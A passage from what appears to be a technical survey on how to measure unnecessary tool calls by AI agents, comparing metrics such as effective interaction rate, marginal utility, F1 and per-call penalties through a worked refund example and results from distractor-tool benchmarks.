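The table shows seven of the models. The numbers of calls include failed runs, while EIR covers only successful ones.

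| Model | Strategic tasks solved | EIR | Calls per task | Routine tasks solved | EIR | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 26.2 | 93.2% | 81.8% | 14.7 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 65.1% | 33.9% | 62.4 | 90.5% | 50.7% | 32.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 60.5% | 50.2% | 24.8 | 93.2% | 72.1% | 18.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.5% | 46.2% | 34.2 | 87.8% | 75.6% | 17.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.2% | 60.6% | 23.9 | 93.2% | 79.9% | 14.9 |
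| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 41.9% | 22.3% | 92.7 | 81.1% | 37.1% | 50.8 |
| Gemini-4-Argon | 39.5% | 54.9% | 21.2 | 83.8% | 66.1% | 21.1 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved the same number of strategic tasks, but Kimi made more than twice as many tool calls. All 27 models had a lower EIR on strategic tasks than on routine ones.

Each model's EIR covers a different set of solved tasks, so comparisons are more reliable when limited to tasks both models solved. Gemini-4-Argon and the earlier Gemini-3.8-Flash solved 105 of the same tasks. On these, Argon averaged 16.4 calls and Flash averaged 36.0, and Argon's EIR was 28.9 points higher. MiMo-V2.6-Pro made 4.6 fewer calls per task than MiMo-V2.6-Flash. Redundant calls accounted for 82% of that difference and Repeats and Errors together for 8%, so a tester who looked only for failed calls and exact duplicates would have missed most of it.

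### What the evidence graph misses

EIR is a proportion, so an agent can score 100% and still make far more calls than it needs. If it reads 32 receipts one by one and each adds a new fact, every call is Effective. *CARE-PO* (2026) is stricter and counts splitting one lookup into several as redundant.

Liu and colleagues accept that an extra call can be justified when a receipt is hard to read, but they give no new credit for checking a fact with a different tool. Their rule for Repeats also ignores anything that changes between the two calls. If the refund agent reads the order, makes the refund and then reads the order again to confirm it, the second read counts as a Repeat, even though its result may be different. A second issue_refund call with the same arguments would also count as a Repeat, even if it paid the customer twice.

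Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs can also leave out useful exploration. In a geometry puzzle, Kimi-K3.1-Pro built several candidate shapes, compared them with the picture and found the right answer in 35 calls, only 8 of which earned credit. Some of the other 27 may well have been wasteful, but trying ideas that turn out to be wrong is a normal part of solving a puzzle, and this could explain some of the lower EIR on strategic tasks. The paper describes how human reviewers could measure how often the program misses useful calls, and sets 10% as the highest acceptable miss rate, but gives no result.

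Building TAE-Bench and running the evaluation cost about $12,000. *ET-Agent* (2026) uses a cheaper method, in which a language model reads the question, the correct answer and the trajectory, and judges whether the agent made any redundant or ineffective calls. A call is redundant if its result repeats earlier content, goes unused or doesn't contribute to the answer. Because the judge is given the correct answer, it may count a search as unnecessary even if the search sensibly ruled out a plausible alternative.

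### Calls that do not improve the expected result

A tool call can return new evidence that makes no difference to the answer. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) studied agents that work with images and text, and found that the agents made most of their tool calls on questions that a comparison system answered correctly without tools. Even the calls that a judge considered informative were often not needed to get the answer right.

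Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, therefore define a call's value by how much it changes the chance of success. They call this *marginal tool utility*. For call number *i*, it is:

Δ(*i*) = P(success, given calls 1 to *i*) − P(success, given calls 1 to *i* − 1)

A call is useful if Δ is above zero. *Tool efficiency*, written η, is the share of an agent's calls that are useful.

The most direct way to measure Δ would be to restart the agent many times from just before the call and just after it, and compare the success rates. To save money, Iskandar and Gamez instead had GPT-5.4 read the trajectory up to each point and decide whether the call had clearly raised the chance of success. This gives the sign of Δ but not its size.

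In tests of the method on 25 software-repair tasks, the agents could read system logs through Grafana/Loki, developers' discussions through Mattermost, and tickets and specifications through Plane. The table shows how many calls the judge considered useful.

| Tool | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Grafana/Loki | 52 of 79 | 26 of 47 |
| Mattermost | 7 of 49 | 3 of 23 |
| Plane | 23 of 76 | 3 of 34 |

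GPT-5.3-Codex fixed 8 of the 25 bugs with all three tools, 9 with only Grafana/Loki, and 6 with none of them. Gemini fixed 9, 9 and 5 under the same conditions. These differences are only a few tasks each, but they support the judge's view that the logs helped and the other two tools mostly didn't.

Removing Mattermost and Plane, which left only Grafana/Loki, also raised average efficiency, from 0.359 to 0.720 for Codex and from 0.367 to 0.593 for Gemini. The scores rose mostly because the agents could no longer call the other two tools. They used the logs about as well as before, with the share of useful Grafana/Loki calls going from 66% to 67% for Codex and from 55% to 53% for Gemini.

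Another problem with the method is that the judge often rated a valid search as useless because it returned no results, even though an engineer can learn from an empty log that a suspected service is working properly. Whether a confirming check seems useful depends on what the judge knows. If the refund agent rereads an order that hasn't changed, restarting the agent before and after the read would give the same success rate, so Δ would be zero. But a judge who didn't know whether the order had changed could reasonably say that the read made success more likely.

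*ToolGate* (2026) has the agent choose an answer immediately before and after each tool call, then records whether the call turned a wrong answer right, turned a right answer wrong or changed nothing. Most calls had no immediate effect, and helpful and harmful changes were about equally common. *TACO* (2026) uses a similar comparison as a training reward, so a call that leaves a right answer right earns zero. This before-and-after comparison suits single lookups better than chains of calls, because when a question needs two lookups, the first may leave the answer wrong and seem useless even though the second depends on it.

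### What the model already knows

Whether a call improves the result depends on the model as well as the task. A web search for a well-known person may help a small model and add nothing for a large one. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this by running each model on the same items twice, once without a tool and once with the tool required.

A model has a *true need* for a tool if its score without the tool falls below an acceptable level. The tool's *true utility* is the model's score with the tool minus its score without it. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a model that scores 0.9 alone can gain at most 0.1. A model can also need a tool that doesn't help, for example when a search returns nothing relevant.

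In one task, models had to describe 500 people, places and other entities from real chat logs. GPT-OSS-120B needed help with 350 of them, and web search improved the factual accuracy of its answer in 44% of those cases. It did well on the other 150 without searching, and web search made 32% of those answers worse. Search left 58% of all 500 answers in the same accuracy band.

Wu and colleagues compared each model's choices with the best choices in hindsight. GPT-5.5 searched for 32% of the entities and scored 0.85, the same as with no searches at all. The ideal policy would have searched for 39% and scored 0.94. GPT-5.5 therefore searched about as often as it should have, but often for the wrong entities. Part of the gap in scores is probably noise, because picking the better of two scores afterwards favors lucky answers. The researchers describe the ideal policy's score as an upper limit,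 since no real agent could follow that policy.

Need was easier to predict than utility. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the models' internal activity, and these generally predicted need better than the models' own statements about whether they needed help. Similar classifiers for utility gave only small and inconsistent gains, probably because utility also depends on what the tool will return.

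In *AdaVDR*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to single steps in a longer task. Their agent answers questions that require both a video and web research. To test a call, they skip it and ask the same model for the information the call was meant to provide. If the model answers correctly, the call was unnecessary for that model.

An agent might identify "the person wearing blue" by finding the right part of the video, choosing a frame, cropping the person and running an image search. If the model can name the person from the original video, it needs none of these steps. If it can't, the researchers test each step separately, since the model might still find a good frame without a tool.

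During training, a call that finds a correct new clue earns full credit if the model needed the call and half credit if it didn't. The test for need always uses the current version of the model, so a call can become unnecessary as the model improves. On a benchmark of 100 video questions, this scoring raised the share of necessary calls from 54.6% to 76.2% and accuracy from 59% to 66%. An agent can still make many calls when a high share of them are necessary. The average number of turns fell from 13.7 to 11.7, still more than double the 5.1 of the model before training, which answered only 37% of the questions correctly.

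When the researchers reduced the half credit to 0.2, the agent made fewer calls, but accuracy fell from 66% to 61%. They suggest that the lower credit weakened the signal for calls that return correct evidence. Another limitation of the test is that a model can guess correctly or remember a fact that may since have changed. Skipping the lookup then does no harm in the test, but it leaves the answer without a source.

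### Choosing a definition

The best definition depends on the kind of test and on what the tester can provide.

| Kind of test | Suitable definition | What the tester must provide |
|---|---|---|
| A short task with a small toolset | Reference list | Every acceptable route, including duplicate tools |
| A simulated system that the tester can reset | Deletion test | The required end state, and the source of each argument |
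| A long task with many possible routes | New evidence | Several independent solutions and a check for each fact |
| Questions that the model might answer alone | Expected result | Runs with and without the tool, for every model tested |

The deletion test is a good default for most distractor-tool tests because the tools are usually simulated, the required end state is known, and the deletion test accepts any route that works. Judging need relative to the model matters less when a task depends on private records, because no model can know a customer's payment number in advance.

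Each of these definitions relies on something the agent couldn't see when it made the call, such as the result, the correct answer or the final state. That is fine for measuring waste, because a call that achieved nothing still took time and money, however sensible it seemed. But to judge the agent's decision, the tester should consider only what the agent knew at the time, and ask whether any plausible result would have changed its next step enough to justify the time and money. By this test, it is reasonable to reread an order that a colleague may have changed, but not to inspect a key after the prompt has ruled out any new information.

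To measure whether an agent rereads data only when it needs to, a tester can use two versions of the same task. In one, colleagues may edit the order at any time, and in the other, the prompt states that the order is locked. An agent with good judgement will reread the order only in the first. An early experiment by Yin suggests that some models would do poorly on this test. When an old register showed a different working key from the current one, the model inspected the current key first in 8 of 20 sessions, compared with 2 of 20 when the two registers agreed. The sign of a past change made the model check more often, even though the current register gave the right key in both cases and the check was no more useful.

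## Scoring completed steps and extra calls together

After labelling an agent's calls, a tester has to turn the labels into a score. An agent can leave out a required call or add an unnecessary one, and any formula that covers both mistakes sets how much one counts relative to the other. Testers often accept the weighting built into a standard formula, and that weighting can change which agent scores higher.

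### Four runs of the refund task

Suppose four agents attempt the refund task, which requires get_order, issue_refund and send_receipt. According to the prompt, the order is locked, so no agent needs to read it twice.

| Run | Calls | Required calls made | Extra calls | Finished? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | get_order, issue_refund, send_receipt | 3 of 3 | 0 | Yes |
| B | The same three, plus list_products and a second get_order | 3 of 3 | 2 | Yes |
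| C | get_order, issue_refund | 2 of 3 | 0 | No, the customer gets no receipt |
| D | None | 0 of 3 | 0 | No |

Most shops would prefer run B to run C, because B wasted a few seconds on two lookups, while C left the customer without a receipt. Several common scores rank C above B.

### Recall and precision

Let *r* be the number of required calls, *n* the number of calls the agent made, and *m* the number of required calls among them, counting each only once. Then:

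recall = *m* / *r*

precision = *m* / *n*

Recall is the share of required calls that the agent made. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that the task required. Run B has a recall of 3/3, or 1, and a precision of 3/5, or 0.60. Run C has a recall of 2/3, or 0.67, and a precision of 1.

*M³-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses both measures on tasks that combine images and text, such as looking up the price of every product in a photograph. It has 232 tools. A language model wrote each reference solution by removing failed and redundant calls from a recorded run, and people then checked the result. A program pairs each of the agent's calls with at most one reference call, which must be to the same tool and have similar enough arguments. Each unpaired agent call lowers precision.

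GPT-5 had the highest recall of the 14 models, at 62.7%, but its precision was only 26.4%, and it averaged 14.8 calls per task. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest precision, at 48.0%, with an average of 2.7 calls and a recall of 19.3%. Someone who saw only the precision figures would think that Haiku was the most disciplined model in the test, when it had left out four fifths of the required calls. (Both models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.)

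Low precision doesn't always mean the agent made unnecessary calls, because a call also goes unmatched if it has the wrong arguments or belongs to a valid solution that differs from the reference.

The score therefore depends on the matching rule. *AuditKIT* (2026) describes an evaluation toolkit in which the tester can require identical arguments, allow additional ones or ignore arguments. Under the last rule, the refund agent still gets credit for calling issue_refund if it sends $20 instead of $200. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) reports separate recall figures for the tools that the agent called and the calls that it got right.

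If a task has several acceptable routes, the tester also has to pick one before scoring the run. *AuditKIT* picks the route that best fits the run and uses it for every score. Without that rule, the tester could compute an agent's recall against one route and its precision against another.

### F1 and the unfinished refund

The usual way to combine precision and recall is their harmonic mean, called F1:

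F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*m* / (*r* + *n*)

Run A scores 1 and run D scores 0. Run B, which finished the refund, scores 6/8, or 0.75. Run C scores higher, at 4/5, or 0.80, even though it left the refund unfinished.

Longer tasks have the same problem. In any task with three or more required calls, two extra calls lower F1 by more than one missing call does. With ten required calls, an agent that makes all ten plus two extra scores 0.91, while an agent that makes only nine scores 0.95. F1 comes from fields such as document search, where finding nine of ten relevant documents is still useful, but an agent that completes nine of ten steps may achieve nothing for the customer.

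On M³-Bench, which agent comes first depends on the measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on F1, calculated from the published precision and recall, with 0.47, and GPT-5 ranked fifth with 0.37. But when a panel of language models judged how fully each agent had completed its tasks, GPT-5 came first with 0.671 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.520.

A tester can give recall more weight by using the F2 score, which treats recall as twice as important as precision. Run B then scores 0.88 and run C scores 0.71. This puts the two runs in the right order, but run C still gets most of the credit even though it didn't finish the task.

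### Exact-set success

*Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (Zhou, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. An attempt succeeds only if the model selects exactly the tools in the reference set, so one missing or extra tool makes it fail. Under this rule, run A passes and the other three fail.

The rule needs no weights, and a model can't score well by calling every tool or none. It suits the task it was written for, in which a model picks tools from a large collection before anything runs. It is too coarse for an agent that acts, because it gives run B the same score as an agent that ignored the customer.

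The name of the score can make this worse. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) counts a task as "finished" only if the agent's calls exactly match the reference calls, including any arguments. Run B would count as unfinished even though the customer has both the money and the receipt.

*Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) scores tool selection by checking only whether each expected tool appears at least once. This measures recall but not precision, so an agent that called every available tool would get full marks. The paper sensibly uses this score only alongside answer accuracy.

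### Counting the extra calls directly

A tester can also leave ratios aside and report the number of extra calls, *x*:

*x* = *n* − *m*

Another option is the number of calls beyond the shortest plan, which is *n* minus the length of the shortest sequence of calls that completes the task. For run B, both figures are 2.

The number of extra calls can differ from the number of calls beyond the shortest plan when an agent doesn't finish. Suppose the shortest plan has three calls, and an agent reads the order, makes the refund, looks at the catalogue and stops. It made one extra call and missed a required one, but because it made three calls in total, it has zero calls beyond the shortest plan. Calls beyond the shortest plan are therefore worth reporting only for finished runs.

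For realistic tasks, nobody may know the shortest plan. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares agents with people. It has 58 ride-hailing tasks in Chinese, with 26 tools and a simulated customer. Human annotators played the support agent, and their median number of calls became the reference for each task. In a sample of 496 successful runs by language models, only 28.8% stayed within that number.

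The simplest measure is the share of runs that call any distractor tool. Here it is one in four, because only run B called list_products. This share is easy to understand, and one run with many distractor calls can't dominate it. But it counts a run with one distractor call the same as a run with fifty, and it leaves out run B's second get_order call because get_order is an essential tool.

### Scores that require a finished task

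To put finished work first, a tester can multiply precision by success, where success is 1 if the task reached its required end state and 0 if it didn't:

score = success × precision

Run A scores 1, run B scores 0.60, and runs C and D score 0.

Researchers who study navigation have long used something similar, called *success weighted by path length*:

score = success × shortest length / max(actual length, shortest length)

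*Mine Odyssey* (2026) uses the path-length score for agents that move around in Minecraft, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for agents' actions. Run B scores 3/5 on this measure too. The two formulas give different scores if an agent finds an equally short route that the tester didn't list. An agent that used find_order instead of get_order would get a precision of only 0.67 against the original list, but a path-length score of 1.

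Both formulas take their exchange rate from the arithmetic. Han and colleagues instead estimated theirs from people's preferences. Annotators read pairs of successful runs of the same task and said which was more efficient, giving 320 votes in all. The score that best fitted those votes was:

score = success × 0.8838^(extra tool calls) × 0.7829^(extra messages to the customer)

Each extra tool call takes about 12% off the score, and each extra message takes about 22% off. Run B, with two extra calls and no extra messages, would score 0.78.

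All three formulas give every failed run a zero, so they can't distinguish run C, which at least returned the money, from run D, or run D from a failed run that also cancelled the wrong order. A tester therefore has to look at the extra calls in failed runs separately.

### Subtracting a penalty for each extra call

A tester who wants to keep partial credit can subtract a fixed amount, λ, for each extra call:

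score = recall − λ*x*

Run B then scores 1 − 2λ, and run C scores 2/3. Run B scores higher when λ is below 1/6. With λ at 0.1, run B scores 0.80 and run C scores 0.67.

This formula at least makes the trade-off between missing and extra calls explicit. But the same λ doesn't suit every task, because each missing call lowers the score by 1/*r*, which is smaller when a task requires more calls. With ten required calls, λ would have to be below 1/20 for a finished run with two extra calls to score higher than a run that missed one. If success replaces recall in the formula, a finished run with two extra calls scores higher than any failed run without extra calls when λ is below 1/2, however many calls the task requires.

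The score also has no lower limit. With λ at 0.1, a finished refund with 11 extra calls scores −0.1, which is worse than run D, where the agent did nothing. If 253 of the 254 identical queries in Funnel's runaway run were unnecessary, that run would score about −24 even with every required call made, and including it with a hundred good runs could sharply lower their average.

A fixed penalty per run avoids this. *ARCHER* (Dixit, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train small models that solve mathematics problems with a calculator. If the reference solution needs no calculator, the model gets 1 point for not using it and 0.8 for using it, however many calls it makes. A correct answer is worth 2 points, so using the calculator needlessly loses a tenth as many points as a wrong answer.

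The penalty does not apply if the reference solution uses the calculator at all. The tool part of the reward then depends on whether the model calls the calculator, receives the results and submits expressions that work. Extra correct calculations do not lower this part of the reward, although other parts discourage long solutions.

In the refund example, run B scores 0.80 with a deduction of 0.2 per run, which puts it ahead of run C, but 0.60 with a deduction of 0.2 per call, which puts it behind. If a paper mentions only "a penalty of 0.2", readers can't tell which agent scores higher.

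| Score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | Undefined |
| F1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Exact-set success | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Extra calls | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Touched a distractor | No | Yes | No | No |
| Success × precision | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall − 0.1 per extra call | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Recall − 0.2 per extra call | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0 |

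### An agent that calls nothing

Run D made no extra calls and called no distractors, so it does as well as run A on those two measures. Its precision is 0/0, which is undefined, so the tester has to decide how to handle it.

Dixit and colleagues divide by 1 when an agent makes no calls, so its precision is 0. This prevents the agent from looking precise, but it also gives it the same score as an agent whose calls were all wrong. The tool precision of 0.00 they report for one model before training could mean either. Leaving out runs with no calls is worse, because an agent could then raise its average precision by making no calls whenever a task looked hard.

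If a task requires no calls and the agent makes none, the agent is correct, but its recall, precision and F1 are all undefined (0/0). *ToolLIFT* (2026) has the same problem when it scores the links between calls in a plan, and it sets F1 to 1 if neither the reference plan nor the model's plan has any links. The same convention makes sense for calls.

*ToolFailBench* (2026) avoids the problem by using two sets of tasks. It reports how often a model skips the tool on 750 tasks that need one, and how often it calls a tool anyway on 250 tasks that need none. A model that never calls tools would score 0% for unnecessary use but 100% for skipping, so the second figure would explain the first. But the two lookups in run B would affect neither figure, because they happened during a task that did need tools.

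### Which runs go into the comparison

Many testers count extra calls only in successful runs, so that agents aren't rewarded for failing quickly. But this can mean comparing agents on different tasks. Suppose one agent finishes ten easy tasks with no extra calls and fails everything else. A second agent does equally well on those ten tasks and also finishes ten harder ones, with four extra calls each. The second agent averages two extra calls per successful run and the first averages none, so the agent that completes more tasks looks more wasteful.

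The effective interaction rate has this weakness too, and the choice of tasks can even reverse which model makes fewer calls. When Liu and colleagues counted all 191 tasks, including failures, MiMo-V2.6-Pro averaged 44.6 calls and MiMo-V2.6-Flash averaged 41.7. On the 102 tasks that both models solved, Pro averaged 28.5 and Flash 33.1. The averages over all tasks are more useful to someone who pays for every run, but the averages over tasks both models solved better show which model does the same job in fewer calls.

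Comparing two models only on the tasks both solved leaves out every task that only one of them could solve, and those are often the interesting ones. The set of shared tasks also changes with each pair of models, so a reader can't combine these comparisons into a single ranking. In the six pairs that Liu and colleagues selected, the set ranged in size from 95 to 158 tasks.

### Averaging runs or pooling calls

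The four refund runs can produce at least four different figures for precision. Eight of the agents' ten calls were required, so the pooled precision is 0.80. The average precision of runs A, B and C is 0.87. Including run D as 0 lowers the average to 0.65, while including it as 1 raises the average to 0.90.

Pooling gives more weight to runs with more calls. If run A is pooled with a run that made one required query and repeated it 253 times, the pooled precision is under 0.02, while the average of the two runs' precisions is about 0.50. The pooled figure is the right one for estimating a bill, because the shop pays for every call, but the average is a better measure of how a typical task goes.

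Zhou, Zhao and colleagues pool the calls from all their runs, whereas *ToolLIFT* averages F1 over tasks. *MCPAgentBench* weights each task by the number of calls in its reference solution, so a task with ten calls counts ten times as much as a task with one. None of these choices is wrong, but "precision" may not mean the same thing in two different papers.

### Repeated calls that disappear

Some scores compare the set of distinct tools that the agent used with the set it should have used. This method counts the two get_order calls in run B as one tool. The agent therefore used four distinct tools, three of them required, and its F1 rises from 0.75 to 0.86, which puts run B ahead of run C.

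The effect can be much larger. An agent that ran the right query 254 times would have a perfect set of tools. Su and Wang (2026), in *LAMMI-Pathology*, compute F1 over distinct tools for an agent that analyzes medical images, and they add a separate redundancy rate to catch repeats. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of financial agents, uses this formula:

redundancy score = 1 − (exact duplicate calls / all calls)

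Run B made one exact duplicate in five calls, so it scores 0.80. This formula doesn't penalize the call to list_products, because the agent made it only once, and an agent could avoid the penalty for repeated searches by changing the search term slightly each time. *FinTrace* also has a language model judge whether each call was relevant to the task.

Counting distinct tools can also mislead in the other direction. If a customer wants refunds on three orders, the agent needs to call issue_refund three times, but it would get full credit after one call if the score were based on tool names. Counting calls with their arguments solves both problems.

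### A needless payment and a needless lookup

In a hypothetical run E, the agent makes the three required calls and then calls issue_refund again, paying the customer another $200. Its precision is 3/4, or 0.75, higher than run B's 0.60. A shop would much rather have two pointless lookups than one pointless payment, so relying on a score that treats all extra calls alike can be dangerous.

A tester could set larger penalties for calls that do more harm. With a penalty of 0.01 for a lookup and 0.5 for a payment, run B would score 0.98 and run E would score 0.50. This is better than penalizing all calls equally, and a developer who trains an agent on a single reward has to choose some penalty for each call.

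The exact penalties are hard to defend, however. They imply that 50 catalogue lookups are as bad as paying a customer twice, which few shops would accept. The penalty is also the same for a $2 payment as for a $2,000 one. A tester who only sorts tools into those that read and those that write would miss the privacy harm of a needless get_shipping_rate call.

Separate counts avoid most of these arguments. *ToolMenuBench* (2026) puts payments in its class of risky distractors, and *ToolChoiceConfusion* counts premature actions only for tools that write, send, update, share or delete. In EffectWorld, Kovalenko and Redchych also classify calls by their effect.

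A lasting change that nobody asked for can also count as a failure to complete the task. Liu and colleagues do this for spreadsheets by checking both the cells the agent had to edit and the parts it had to leave alone. Under this rule, run E fails and scores 0 on success × precision. Precision then has to account only for extra calls that changed nothing, and treating those alike distorts the score less. The rule is harsh on small, reversible changes, but for a shop that handles other people's money it is a better default than a table of penalties.

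### One number or several

A single score is useful because developers need one number to optimize when training a model, and buyers need a way to rank the models they are comparing. Separate scores are also easy to do well on one at a time. An agent can avoid extra calls by doing nothing, and it may get perfect recall by calling every tool.

A combined score can also show differences that a success rate does not. On the 14 RideWay tasks that Han and colleagues kept for validation, GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off and Claude Opus 4.6 both succeeded 88.1% of the time, but their efficiency scores on successful runs differed by 11 points. The model with the highest success rate over all 58 tasks, 87.4%, ranked only tenth for efficiency on the validation tasks.

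But very different agents can get the same combined score. *SmallPlan* (2025) repeats a well-known example of this for success weighted by path length. An agent that completes half its tasks by the shortest route scores 0.5, and so does an agent that completes all of them by routes twice as long as necessary. If the agents handled refunds for a shop, the first would leave half the customers without a refund, while the second would cost slightly more to run.

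RideWay also provides evidence that the number of tool calls is a poor guide to waste. Han and colleagues tested their score on pairs of runs that they had not used to set the penalties. When the runs differed in the number of extra messages, the score matched the annotator's preference in 90.6% of pairs. In the 22 pairs that differed only in tool calls, it matched in half, because the annotator preferred the run with fewer calls in 11 pairs and the run with more calls in the other 11.

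Those 11–11 votes were probably not just guesses, because a second annotator judged 23 pairs of this kind and agreed with the first on 78.3% of them. The annotators could apparently distinguish calls that had protected the customer's wishes from calls that had achieved nothing, which a count can't show. The samples are small and come from one kind of service, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

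RideWay treats every call above the human reference as extra, including useful checks. A distractor-tool test should do better because the tester labels each call as necessary or unnecessary before counting. The tester still has to decide how heavily to penalize unnecessary calls, and that depends on where the agent will be used. A company that pays for each database query may choose a high λ, while a hospital that would accept almost any number of extra lookups to avoid a missed step should choose a very low one.

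A combined score is reasonable for training or for a first sort, as long as the separate figures appear beside it. *ToolSearcher* (2026) reports precision, recall, F1 and exact match together. Publishing the value of λ at which two agents swap ranks also helps, because readers can then apply their own priorities instead of relying on the tester's λ. For example, a report might state that B beats C if λ is below 1/6.

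### What to publish

Even a measure based on useful work needs a plain count next to it. On 127 tasks that both models solved, Kimi-K3.1-Pro made 2.8 fewer calls than Kimi-K3, but the share of its calls that produced new evidence was 2.6 points lower. Liu and colleagues conclude from such cases that testers should report both kinds of figure. For a distractor-tool test, a full report would include:

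- the share of runs that reached the required end state, and the share of required calls made
- the number of extra calls per run, split into distractors and needless repeats, with the median and the worst case as well as the average
- the share of runs that touched any distractor
- every unrequested payment, deletion, message or other lasting change, including those in failed runs
- the number of runs with no calls, and the value that the tester gave to their precision
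- the rules for matching calls, choosing between routes and averaging
- results on the tasks that both agents finished, for any claim that one is more efficient than another
- the formula and weights behind any combined score
- the trajectories, so that other people can score them differently

If runs A to D are treated as four attempts by one agent, the agent finished two of the four refunds and made 8 of the 12 required calls. It made two extra calls in the same run, one to a distractor and one that needlessly repeated an earlier call. It made no unrequested changes, and in one run it made no calls.

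## What happens when unneeded tools are added

Adding tools that a task doesn't need can cause three kinds of harm. The agent may make wrong or extra calls, fail a task it would otherwise have finished, or stop answering questions it could have answered from memory. Each can happen without the others. When *ToolChoiceConfusion* gave Nova 2 Lite all 100 tools, for example, the model made wrong calls but still finished every task. Most experiments measure only one or two of these harms.

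### Full menus and filtered menus

The largest experiment is *ToolMenuBench*, with 26,460 runs. Seven models from Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI each attempted 30 office tasks, such as updating a calendar event or drafting a reply to an email. The researchers tested the same tasks with menus of 25, 100 and 250 tools, adding distractors to reach each size. They also compared six rules for choosing which tools the model sees at each step. They used seven sets of distractors, one with mixed types and six with a single type each. Five of these types match the classes in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, and the sixth is tools that accept the same arguments as the right tool but do something else.

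The table gives the results for the mixed set, averaged over all the models and menu sizes.

| Tools shown at each step | Average number shown | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 125 | 32.1% | 2.78 | 56,062 |
| Best 5 by keyword | 4.80 | 22.1% | 2.56 | 3,200 |
| Best 10 by keyword | 9.54 | 22.4% | 2.59 | 5,356 |
| All executable tools | 25.95 | 24.0% | 3.40 | 13,522 |
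| All tools on any valid path | 26.24 | 24.0% | 3.40 | 13,697 |
| Only the next needed tool | 0.99 | 85.7% | 0.53 | 1,125 |

Showing the model only the next tool it needed raised completion by 54 points. This gain overstates the harm from distractors, because the filter also reveals which tool to call next. A fairer comparison would show all the tools each task needs and no others, but the experiment doesn't include one.

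Some failures also have little to do with distractors. When shown a single tool, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nova 2 Lite finished every task, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 62.2% and averaged 1.17 wrong calls per task. The paper lists call formatting and refusals among the differences between models that can affect its results.

As in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, the keyword filters did worse than the full menu. In two other studies, shortlists left out tools that the model needed. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), a search step found 65% of the needed tools in a catalogue of 200 and 44% in a catalogue of 2,000. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), four models had pass rates between 37.3% and 54.0% when each task came with about eight suitable tools. When a search step instead picked four tools from a catalogue of 1,168, even the best model couldn't call a tool that the search had missed, and the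 gap between the best and worst model shrank from 16.7 points to 6.0.

The result for tools on any valid path differs from that in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, where showing every tool on the path led to 99% completion. *ToolChoiceConfusion* used the shortest path and showed about two tools. The filter here accepted tools on any valid path, which was too loose a definition to exclude most distractors. It showed 26 tools, slightly more than the number of executable ones.

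The results in *ToolMenuBench* also don't show which type of distractor does the most harm. For each type, the paper reports only the best filter's score, which ranges from 84.4% for tools that are useful only later to 90.6% for near-duplicates. The best filter was always the one that shows a single tool, so hardly any distractors reached the models.

### When an extra call spoils the task

*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) includes the baseline that *ToolMenuBench* lacks. Its generator, FuncBenchGen, makes up functions with random names. Each function takes one or more numbers and returns another number, and the model has to find the value of a target variable by calling the right functions in the right order. A function that receives a wrong input returns a wrong number without any error message. Because the names and values are random, the model can't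 know the answer in advance, so it can't skip any required function.

The researchers used 5, 10 or 20 required functions and added 0, 10, 20 or 40 irrelevant ones. The table shows GPT-5's results. "All settings" combines the runs with and without irrelevant functions.

| Required functions | Success, none added | Success, all settings | Calls per failed run, none added | Calls per failed run, all settings |
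|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.0% | 72.5% | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 28.9% | 38.2% | 9.6 | 13.0 |
| 20 | 14.0% | 15.0% | 17.6 | 23.7 |

GPT-5 seems to do better with irrelevant functions when the task needs ten calls, but the 28.9% comes from only 45 runs, and a gap of this size could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate was lower across all settings than with none added at every length, by 18.5 points with five required functions and by 4 to 6 points with more. (Newer models have since replaced both.)

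Most of the extra calls made when irrelevant functions were added occurred in failed runs, so a tester who counted them only in successful runs would have missed most of them. GPT-5's successful runs with five required functions went from 5.0 calls to only 5.4. The true increase may be larger than measured, because the harness stopped each run at twice the minimum number of calls.

An unneeded call can waste time and also lead the agent to use a wrong value later. In one recorded run, GPT-5 called two irrelevant functions in its seventh and eighth calls. In its ninth, it passed the output of one of them to a required function, although it had obtained the correct value four calls earlier. In the refund task, an unneeded catalogue lookup is harmless if the agent ignores the result, but not if it refunds the catalogue price.

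### Number, similarity and length

Designers can make a toolset harder to use by adding more distractors or by making them more similar to the needed tools. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied both in *TOOLMATH*. They turned worked solutions to competition mathematics problems into 12,369 small tools, such as one that adds two vectors, and kept 7,699 problems that models could solve with them. They measured each problem's length as the number of steps that must be done in sequence.

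For each problem, the model received the needed tools and 5, 10, 20 or 50 distractors. The researchers chose the distractors at five levels of similarity:

1. tools from a different branch of mathematics
2. tools picked at random
3. tools from the same branch
4. tools whose descriptions were closest in meaning to those of the needed tools
5. tools that shared the most keywords with the needed tools, with closeness in meaning as a tie-breaker

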